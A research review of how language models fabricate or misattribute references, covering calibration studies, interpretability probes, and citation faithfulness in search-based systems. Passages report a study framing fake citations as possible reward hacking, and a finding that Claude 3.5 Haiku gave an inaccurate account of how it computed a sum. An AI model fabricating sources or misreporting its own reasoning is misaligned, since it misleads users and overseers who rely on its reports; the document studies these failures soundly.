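Most research on confidence uses quiz questions and measures whether an answer is true. It does not directly address whether a reference exists, supports a claim, or was the source of that claim. Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which also influenced the direct queries. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models' probabilities for the options closely matched their accuracy.

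This calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, which the largest model then chose too rarely. A request for references can pose the same problem, because sometimes the right answer is that no such paper exists.

Kadavath and colleagues then had a model propose an answer and judge whether that answer was true. Without examples, the model usually gave "true" a probability close to 50%, whether or not the answer was right. Its judgments improved after it was given 20 worked examples, and improved further when the prompt included other answers it had given to the same question. For instance, if the model had proposed James Monroe as the third US president, the prompt would show that it had also proposed Thomas Jefferson twice.

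They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a task of completing passages from stories. The predictions might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, they compared two models with similar ability but different pretraining data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's.

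More recent models can give useful confidence estimates without special training, at least on trivia. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to state their confidence in each answer. On 99 questions, the AUC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Checking each answer against three more from the same model worked less well, with AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

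Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight appeared again in all three extra runs. This is weak evidence because there were so few errors, but it suggests that repeating a question may be less effective at exposing false claims than invented references, since a model can repeat a common misconception every time.

Meyer and colleagues also show how sensitive such tests are to their methods. When they reworded the request for confidence but kept the answers the same, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% line. They also checked every apparent error by hand and found seven correct answers that the software had marked wrong. If a test marks a confident, correct answer wrong, the model looks overconfident. The same would happen if a database search failed to find a real reference.

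### What post-training changes

Post-training usually makes a model's probabilities less reliable. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after training on human ratings, but that raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities, largely fixed this on three different tests. When there are only two options, such as true and false, a higher temperature moves every probability closer to 50% but keeps them in the same order. The training had therefore distorted the probabilities without destroying the information in them, though the researchers warned that more intensive training might do more damage.

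Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by sampling many answers to a question and grouping those that meant the same thing. If 70% of the answers name Paris as the capital of France, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. By this measure, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning first.

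They explain the good calibration as a by-product of pretraining. Suppose a model was right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agreed. Making the popular answer slightly less likely would reduce its training loss, so pretraining should already have made that change. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to reach, and this is harder when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. The argument is partly proved and partly conjecture. It may matter for references because sampling them repeatedly is a similar test, but it concerns pretraining, and the models people use for literature reviews have all had post-training.

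*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. It compares pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the pretrained versions, 0.193 for the post-trained ones, and 0.220 for the post-trained ones when they also used the chat format, which has separate turns for user and assistant. Post-training did make the models slightly more accurate.

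The format mattered more when the researchers asked the models directly for their confidence. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as part of the user's message. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was 27 points when the models used a scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers.

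Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking about it. For a literature review, a user would paste the references into a new chat and ask whether they exist. This is easy to try, but the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Lowering every confidence score also reduces an overconfident model's calibration error, so the improvement does not show that the model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

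Developers can also train the stated confidence itself. Rewarding a model only for correct answers leaves its confidence untrained, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out, so some researchers add a penalty that depends on the confidence. One suitable penalty is the squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected penalty is

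$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$$

This is smallest when $c=p$, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. Exaggerating doesn't improve its score, as it can under scoring rules that reward guessing.

In one experiment in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed at about 35%. A model that always said "36%" could also get a low ECE, but its average squared penalty (the Brier score) would be about 0.23. The trained model's was 0.166, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is uncertain whether this kind of training would help with references, because the predictions that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia transferred poorly to some other tasks.

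### Declining to give a reference

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. In the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, only two of the 26 models did this often. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, both on the grounds that they could not supply reliable details. Every other model declined less than 3% of the time. The experiment included large models released in the first half of 2026, which earlier counts of references written from memory omitted. Across the five models released that year, 35.3% of responses were fabricated.

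Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of fabrication, at 10.2% of all its responses, but 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. For every 100 requests, it supplied about 38 real papers and 10 fabricated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, supplied at least 84 real papers and 13 fabricated ones. A user who chose Opus 4.8 over Sonnet 4.5 would have avoided about three fabricated references and missed at least 46 real papers.

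We can't tell from this whether Opus 4.8 declined at random, because nobody knows what it would have written if it had answered every time. Topaz and colleagues checked only whether the papers existed and had the right details. Some of the real papers that Sonnet 4.5 supplied may have had little to do with the passage, and declining would then have been better. To find out whether a model declines at the right times, researchers could make it answer the same requests anyway and count the false references.

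Open models seem to decline even less. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions on law, medicine and computing-related science. A third of the questions had no correct citation. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. The models hardly ever declined, even when the prompt allowed it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in the three pretrained models they came from.

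This fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, but it is not strong evidence that post-training makes models worse at judging what they know. The post-trained models cited more, which gave them more chances to fabricate. Naboulsi concedes that the models may have been following instructions, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training. Some of the fabrication rates are also too high, because the model that judged the citations became worse at finding real works as the study went on.

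### Confidence about support and about sources

The experiments on references by Agrawal and colleagues, Naser, Topaz and colleagues, and Naboulsi mainly test whether the cited work exists. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the cited work supports the claim. Alrajeh asked three free models which article of the European GDPR or its Saudi counterpart covers a given subject, and had them state their confidence. Most of the false citations were to real articles about something else, so they are unsupported citations, although Alrajeh calls them fabricated.

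The models were nearly always right when asked to find an article of the GDPR, but right no more than 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Their confidence was only slightly lower when they were wrong, averaging 0.91 for the 90 false citations and 0.95 for correct responses. Of the 90 false citations, 82 had a confidence of at least 0.8. The prompt allowed the models to answer that no such article existed, so they were not forced to guess.

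Alrajeh concludes that no cut-off could separate good citations from bad ones without rejecting most of the correct answers. The averages alone don't prove this. In the example of ten references, the real ones averaged 96.5% and the fabricated ones 91.5%, yet every real reference scored higher than every fabricated one. Alrajeh reports that the two sets of scores overlapped in the study, but gives no AUC to show how much. The study is also small (372 responses), and an article number is easier to check than a claim about what a scientific paper found.

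None of these experiments measured a model's confidence about where a claim came from. The indirect query comes closest, because a model that names the same authors for a reference every time has probably seen that reference in training. But this does not show that the claim came from the reference. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's predicted chance of answering correctly rose when the prompt included a relevant source. Because the source was in the prompt, this result does not show whether a model can identify a source it learned from earlier.

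The training experiments with labelled documents would allow a direct test, because the researchers knew which document contained each fact. They could ask the model how confident it is in each citation and calculate the ECE and AUC.

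## Studies of the model's internal workings

Tests of confidence rely on what a model writes, but the model may have internal signals about gaps in its knowledge that don't appear in its text. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for these signals directly.

### Probes, features and interventions

For each token, a model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates them in each layer. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from text to text.

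A probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations. To build one, researchers record a model's activations on statements or references they have already checked, then fit a formula that separates true from false. The usual formula is

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ contains a weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the token is part of something false.

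A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. A single activation seldom corresponds to one such thing, because each helps to represent many. Researchers therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They label each pattern by reading the texts in which it is active, so the label is an interpretation.

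Probes and features can show that certain activations accompany errors, but not that the model uses them. A feature that is active on invented titles may just respond to odd wording. To test whether a feature affects the model's output, researchers use an intervention, in which they strengthen or weaken the feature while the model runs and keep the prompt the same. If the model then declines a question it would otherwise answer, the feature can affect whether the model answers. Any large enough disturbance might have the same effect, so a good experiment also changes random features for comparison.

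### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They used two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and asked them about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

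One feature was active mainly on known names of all four kinds, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active mainly on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". It was also active more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names and altered its internal features. Without any changes, the model declined to answer some of the questions. It declined nearly all of them when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when they stopped the model from producing that feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

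Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version that had only been pretrained. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to decline by using a distinction it could already make. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also very strong, adding a pattern about twice as large as the activations. They therefore show what the features can do, but not how much they normally contribute.

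### Why a model names the wrong paper

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Researchers at Anthropic built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million features, traced which features contributed to an answer, and then tested their explanation by intervening in the original model.

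In a chat, Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it had no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers traced the refusal to "can't answer" features that the chat format itself activates, so declining appears to be the default in a chat. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppress this default, and the model answers "Basketball".

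Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the explanation predicts that it would.

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it declined.

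| Question | Known-name or known-answer features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sport played by Michael Batkin | Too weak to stop a refusal | Declines |
| Sport played by Michael Jordan | Active | Correct |
| Paper by Josh Batson | Known-answer features inactive | Declines |
| Paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | A real paper by other people |

In the Karpathy question, the known-name features were apparently active enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. Having started to answer, it produced a plausible title. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, the model eventually declined. It had therefore treated recognising the name as if it were knowing the answer.

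A request for a literature review might similarly suppress the default before the model has produced any references, because it names a familiar subject and usually no unfamiliar author. That would fit the finding that most models hardly ever decline to give references, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test it.

A model can also work out part of a reference without having memorized the paper. In one example, the text cited an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku had to predict the year. Given the journal's founding year, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Haiku calculated this with some of the features it uses for ordinary addition. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The same calculation would give a matching year for an invented article, so a matching volume and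 year are weak evidence that a reference is real.

These examples are selected successes. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The Karpathy case shows that a model can produce a wrong reference in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Detecting invented names while the model writes

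In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references as a model writes them. They worked mainly with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and repeated the main tests on three others. The prompts asked for long, detailed answers, and about 1,000 prompts also asked for references throughout.

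Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or reference in the answers and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers treated the last two groups as hallucinated, so they probably mislabelled some real but obscure references. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the procedure found 729 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

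The table gives each method's AUC for ranking hallucinated details above supported ones in the larger Llama model's answers:

| Method | Long answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 0.706 | 0.812 |
| Spread of probability over possible next tokens | 0.712 | 0.842 |
| Variation in meaning across ten samples | 0.714 | 0.810 |
| Simple probe | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| Probe with small trained additions to the model | 0.905 | 0.983 |

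The probes' advantage was greatest on long answers, which are closer to literature reviews. But the scores combine all kinds of details, so the AUC for references alone could differ.

The best probe detected 72% of the hallucinated details at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 900 supported details and 100 hallucinated ones, it would flag 72 of the hallucinated details and 90 of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

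Stopping the larger Llama model whenever the probe's score passed a threshold raised its accuracy on the short factual questions it answered from 27.9% to 50.4%, but cut the share it answered from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and correct ones from 21 to 10.

The labels depended partly on whether a name or reference was right in its context, so the probes sometimes flagged a false statement about a real person or event. But the researchers list false relationships between real things as a weakness of the method. Citing a real paper for a claim it does not support is an error of this kind.

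A probe trained on one model also worked almost as well on text that another model had written, with an AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so a small open model could check the output of a commercial one. But the result also means that a probe may be responding to how familiar a name is to the model reading the text, or to how invented names tend to look, rather than to gaps in the writing model's knowledge. Naser's classifier, for example, ranked references well from their text alone.

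Two papers from October 2026, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) and *Grounding Probes* (2026), develop this use of a second model as an observer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses only the model's own activations and adds trainable inputs to make the signal easier to read. All three papers are about hallucination in general rather than invented references.

### Separate signals for authors, titles and dates

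The closest study of references is *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, which trained a separate probe for each part of a reference in the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Each probe had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part it was trained for, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on other parts, so a probe that could detect false authors was almost useless for detecting false titles. The probes transferred noticeably better between parts in a second model, from Mistral, so this separation may not be general.

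Some of these probes may detect wording rather than a signal of ignorance. The probe for years worked best in layer 2 of 64, where the activations still mostly reflect the tokens. It could have learned that recent years are more often wrong, a pattern Xu and colleagues found in their test. The probe for authors worked best in layer 46, which is harder to explain by wording alone.

The researchers then picked out between 30 and 224 neurons (single units within the model) for each part of a reference, choosing those whose activity accompanied errors. They silenced or amplified these while the model wrote new references. The table shows the percentage of references in which the part in question was correct:

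| Part | No change | Its neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Its neurons amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Journal or other venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

The paper's abstract states that silencing the neurons improves performance "across fields", but the table shows clear gains only for titles and authors, and performance on years and venues got worse. Each condition had only about 100 references, so the gain for titles amounts to six or seven references and could be due to chance.

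The researchers regard the losses from amplification as the clearest evidence that these neurons cause errors, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles. Silencing a few random neurons out of 1.8 million had already lowered the share of correct titles by 16 points, so the model's choice of references seems sensitive to almost any disturbance. The probes are reasonable evidence that false details can be detected in the activations, but the evidence for specific "hallucination neurons" is weak.

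### What a model can report about itself

If a model's activations contain a signal of ignorance, the simplest way to use it would be to ask the model. Obeso and colleagues showed Llama models sentences from the models' own answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task helped only a little. GPT-4 did much better when Agrawal and colleagues asked it directly about titles it had generated, so the weak result may not apply to stronger models or to questions about a single reference.

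Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature weakened this tendency for known names, so the feature has some influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. It had a much larger effect on whether the model declined to answer a question.

A model can also give a wrong account of how it reached a right answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But one group of the features they traced estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

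The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process. The same could apply when a model names, as its own source for a claim, the paper that people usually cite for it.

Other experiments test whether a model can ever report its internal state correctly. In a method first published in 2025, researchers record a model's activation pattern for a concept, add that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because they added the pattern themselves, they know what the model should report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models can sometimes notice the added concept and name it.

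Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, and less capable models did much worse. VentureBeat reports that the 20% rate was under the best conditions and that the models often added details nobody could verify. It quotes Lindsey calling the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Later work supports part of this result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms, so their models were not just answering "yes" every time. They found that detection was strongest in post-trained models acting as assistants, and they attribute the ability mainly to post-training.

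Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. These models could also detect that something had happened, but they could not reliably identify the concept the researchers had added and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Noticing a disturbance and identifying it may therefore be separate abilities. If the same is true of references, a model might correctly report that something is wrong with a reference but invent the explanation.

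None of these experiments tested whether a model can say where it learned something. A feature for a known name shows at most that the model can recall facts about it. In the introspection experiments, researchers asked the model about a pattern in its current activations, whereas the source of a fact lies in the model's training, and ordinary pretraining does not preserve a record of it. In the Karpathy example, a reliable report of weak recognition could have prevented the wrong answer, but it would not have revealed which documents the model learned from that Karpathy works on deep learning.

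## Tests of systems that search before they write

A system that searches the web or a database before it answers can record which documents it gave the model. Searching largely settles whether a cited work exists, because the system has usually just fetched it. It helps only partly to establish whether the work supports the claim, and hardly at all to establish whether the model took the claim from that work.

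### From query to citation

Suppose someone asks such a system whether afternoon naps improve memory in old age. It works through five steps:

1. The model turns the question into search queries, such as "napping word recall older adults".
2. A search engine or database returns a ranked list of pages or papers.
3. Software or the model selects the most promising ones, often keeping only short passages.
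4. The software places these in the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.
5. The model adds citations as it writes, or the system looks for a source for each sentence afterwards.

Wallat and colleagues built a system that cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens. A keyword search returned 30 passages for each question, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went to the model. The model wrote its answer first without citations and then again with them.

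"Deep research" products repeat these steps many times and produce long reports. In some, "researcher" models search and write notes, and an "orchestrator" model combines the notes into a report.

The system's log can list the queries, the pages it fetched and the passages it gave to the model. If a cited paper is missing from the log, the model recalled it, invented it, or copied it from the reference list of something the system fetched. If the paper is in the log, the model could have used it, but the log can't show whether it did. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, the search tools that OpenAI and Google offer to developers return the queries and the web addresses of the sources, while Anthropic's returns only the addresses. None of these tools shows whether the model copied a detail from a page or recalled it.

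A model that has fetched documents still predicts each token from both its weights and the text in its context. Suppose the system fetches Tarrow and Obuya's invented paper, which reports that older people who napped remembered more words but doesn't give the length of the naps. The model has also learned from magazine articles that half an hour is the ideal nap. It writes "Afternoon naps of about thirty minutes improve word recall in adults over seventy" and cites the paper. The figure of thirty minutes came from the model's weights, but the log would be the same if it had come from the paper. A reader who opened the paper would notice that the figure is missing. If the paper had mentioned thirty minutes, the reader could not tell where the model got the figure.

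### Invented papers and dead links

Models that search the web now invent few papers. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of these problems, 0.6% were fabrications. If each model gave about the same number of references, roughly 11 of the 8,050 were invented. Topaz and colleagues used a different task without search, and found that 35.3% of responses from models released in 2026 were fabricated.

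In 77% of the problem cases, a valid PubMed number led to a different article. Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they never made, but a wrong number doesn't show that. If the title and authors are right, the reference is erroneous, but the paper may still support the claim, and a reader can find it by searching for the title.

Shin and colleagues also had a language model check 270 references that experts had already judged. The model caught 60 of the 62 with problems and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. The tools that Badalova and Mayr tested wrongly flagged at least 28% of sound references, though these tools first had to extract the references from PDFs.

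Deep research reports often cite web pages as well as papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links that ten systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. It counted a link as dead if the page returned an error or did not load, and as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, also had no copy from any date. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows five of them:

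| System | Links per answer | Dead links | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

The average Gemini deep research report therefore had about 21 dead links, 15 of which may never have worked. The average OpenAI report had about four, and only one or two of those had no archived copy.

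The paper reports that deep research systems hallucinate a larger share of their links than systems with ordinary search, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But it tested only two deep research systems, and Gemini's supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's had a lower hallucination rate than any of the OpenAI models with ordinary search. The result may therefore reflect how Google built one product rather than a general weakness of long reports.

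The paper also calls its hallucination rates lower bounds, partly because the archive is incomplete. But gaps in the archive would raise the measured rates, since a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. The measured rates could be too low if some websites send visitors from invented addresses to the home page instead of showing an error message, because those addresses would pass as live.

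None of the dead links from four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, had an archived copy. The paper suggests that these models may have written addresses without fetching the pages, because a system that relies on a search index should occasionally return a page that has since gone offline. This is plausible, but the sample is small, at about 20 to 35 dead links per model.

A second test covered 168,021 links that newer models gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links varied most across fields for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

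Dead links are fairly easy to remove. When the models could call a small program that tests links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown of the final answers gives somewhat higher figures, including 1.8% hallucinated links for GPT-5.1. In preliminary trials, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the program but kept producing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

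The program tests only whether a page loads. A model that has to replace a dead link could pass the test with any working page on the subject, even one that doesn't support the sentence.

### Getting the details right

A model that finds a paper may still describe it incorrectly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, by asking for the reference details of 931 papers. BibTeX is a standard format for storing such details. The papers came from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were heavily cited, some had hardly any citations, and some were from 2025 or 2026.

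The request always gave the paper's title and at least the first author's name, so the models had only to find a known paper and fill in the rest. They got every applicable detail right in 50.9% of the 2,793 entries. The table shows how often each detail was correct, averaged across the models:

| Detail | All papers | Heavily cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
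| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The figures for authors overstate accuracy, because the request had already supplied the name. Accuracy fell to about 80% when every author's surname had to match. Most of the errors in titles were small differences in wording or formatting, so the title figures understate accuracy.

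Most of the errors were also omissions. Of all the details checked, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% belonged to another paper or the wrong version of the same one. Only 14 entries had three or more details from the wrong source, which the paper took as a sign that a model had described a different work. A missing issue number is unlikely to mislead anyone, so the figure of 50.9% makes the models look less reliable than they were. But the papers in this test were chosen in advance, and in a literature review the models would also have to choose which papers to cite.

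The paper attributes the lower accuracy on recent papers to heavy reliance on memory, even when search is available. It says the model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs the details from memory instead of copying them. That may well happen, but according to the paper's own footnote, the search tools do not show whether a detail was copied or recalled.

Recent papers are also harder to find, because databases and search engines take time to index them. GPT-5's accuracy was 59.7% on artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026. Both groups are newer than its training data, so slow indexing explains the drop better than memory does. Searching more did not solve the problem. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini eight, yet on recent papers GPT-5 got 56.9% of the details right and Gemini 83.4%.

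Copying details from a database works better than having a model write them. In one test, GPT-5 and Claude had a lookup tool that returns the publisher's record of a paper. With it, GPT-5 got every detail right in 69.2% of its entries, up from 46.1%, and Claude in 70.4%, up from 53.0%. However, 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong or went missing.

In a second version, software fetched the database record and the model then revised its original entry to match. Across all three models, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revisions made only 0.8% of the correct details wrong. The paper concludes that searching and revising should be separate steps. However, the software looked up each paper using the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own records, whereas in the first version the models had to find these themselves. Some of the extra improvement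 may come from starting with the right identifier.

The same paper describes a study by Szeider with a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from deliberately vague descriptions. Using web search, it produced a perfect entry for 28.2% of them. The share rose to 82.7% when the system exported the record from a database without letting the model rewrite it.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

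AI search engines have given unsupported citations since they first appeared. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four early systems (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) on 1,450 questions each. The questions included Google searches, Reddit posts and essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four people then judged whether the cited pages supported the answers.

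"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" (2023) measured the share of sentences that were fully supported by their citations and the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to. For example, an answer might have two sentences that each cite a page that fully supports them, one that cites a page that doesn't support it, and one with no citation. The first rate would then be one half and the second two thirds. Across the four systems, the rates were 51.5% and 74.5%. Checking only the citations would therefore make the systems look more reliable than checking every sentence.

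One answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited reported only that researchers had used the telescope for the first time to confirm that such a planet exists. The page was real and on the right subject, and the two statements share most of their words.

Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied sentences usually match their source, but they may not answer the question.

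The systems have changed a great deal since these rates were measured. But SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues' 2025 study of medical answers, still found about 30% of GPT-4o's statements unsupported when it used web search. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, concludes that a working link does not ensure a fully supported answer, and that even a source that supports a claim may be unsuitable for the reader's purpose, for instance because it is out of date or studied a different population.

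Search makes claims easier to check because it gives the reader a real document to open. It can also help the model write accurately, since the relevant passage is in its input. But a model can overstate a paper's findings even with the text in its input, as the summaries collected by Peters and Chin-Yee showed, and the search may have returned only an abstract or a short extract. Knauer and colleagues examined oncology guideline drafts written by models with web access and found that the drafts still confused the results of different trials.

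### Citing a source the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses citations by matching words. They gave questions that people had typed into Google to Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. For example, the model might answer that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin and cite a passage saying so.

The researchers took the short phrase that carried the citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. The phrase had no context there, so the passage gave no reason to believe the answer. They then ran the question again with the altered passage in the input. In 63–70% of cases the model repeated the original statement, and the researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage for it:

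| Passage to which they added the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, meaning that the model did not rely on the cited document. But the experiment measured only how often the model cited a document after words from the answer were planted in it. The rate of unfaithful citations in normal use could be much lower, because ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. It could also be higher, because a real document on the subject will often already contain the words of the answer.

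Citing the altered passage does not prove that the answer came from the model's weights. The model may have taken the answer from the original passage, then cited every passage that contained the same words. In that case the extra citation would be false, but the answer would still have come from a retrieved document. Wallat and colleagues also assume that adding the phrase did not change which passages the model relied on, and they acknowledge that confirming this would require examining the model's internals. They tested only one model, on short factual questions, and call for tests on others.

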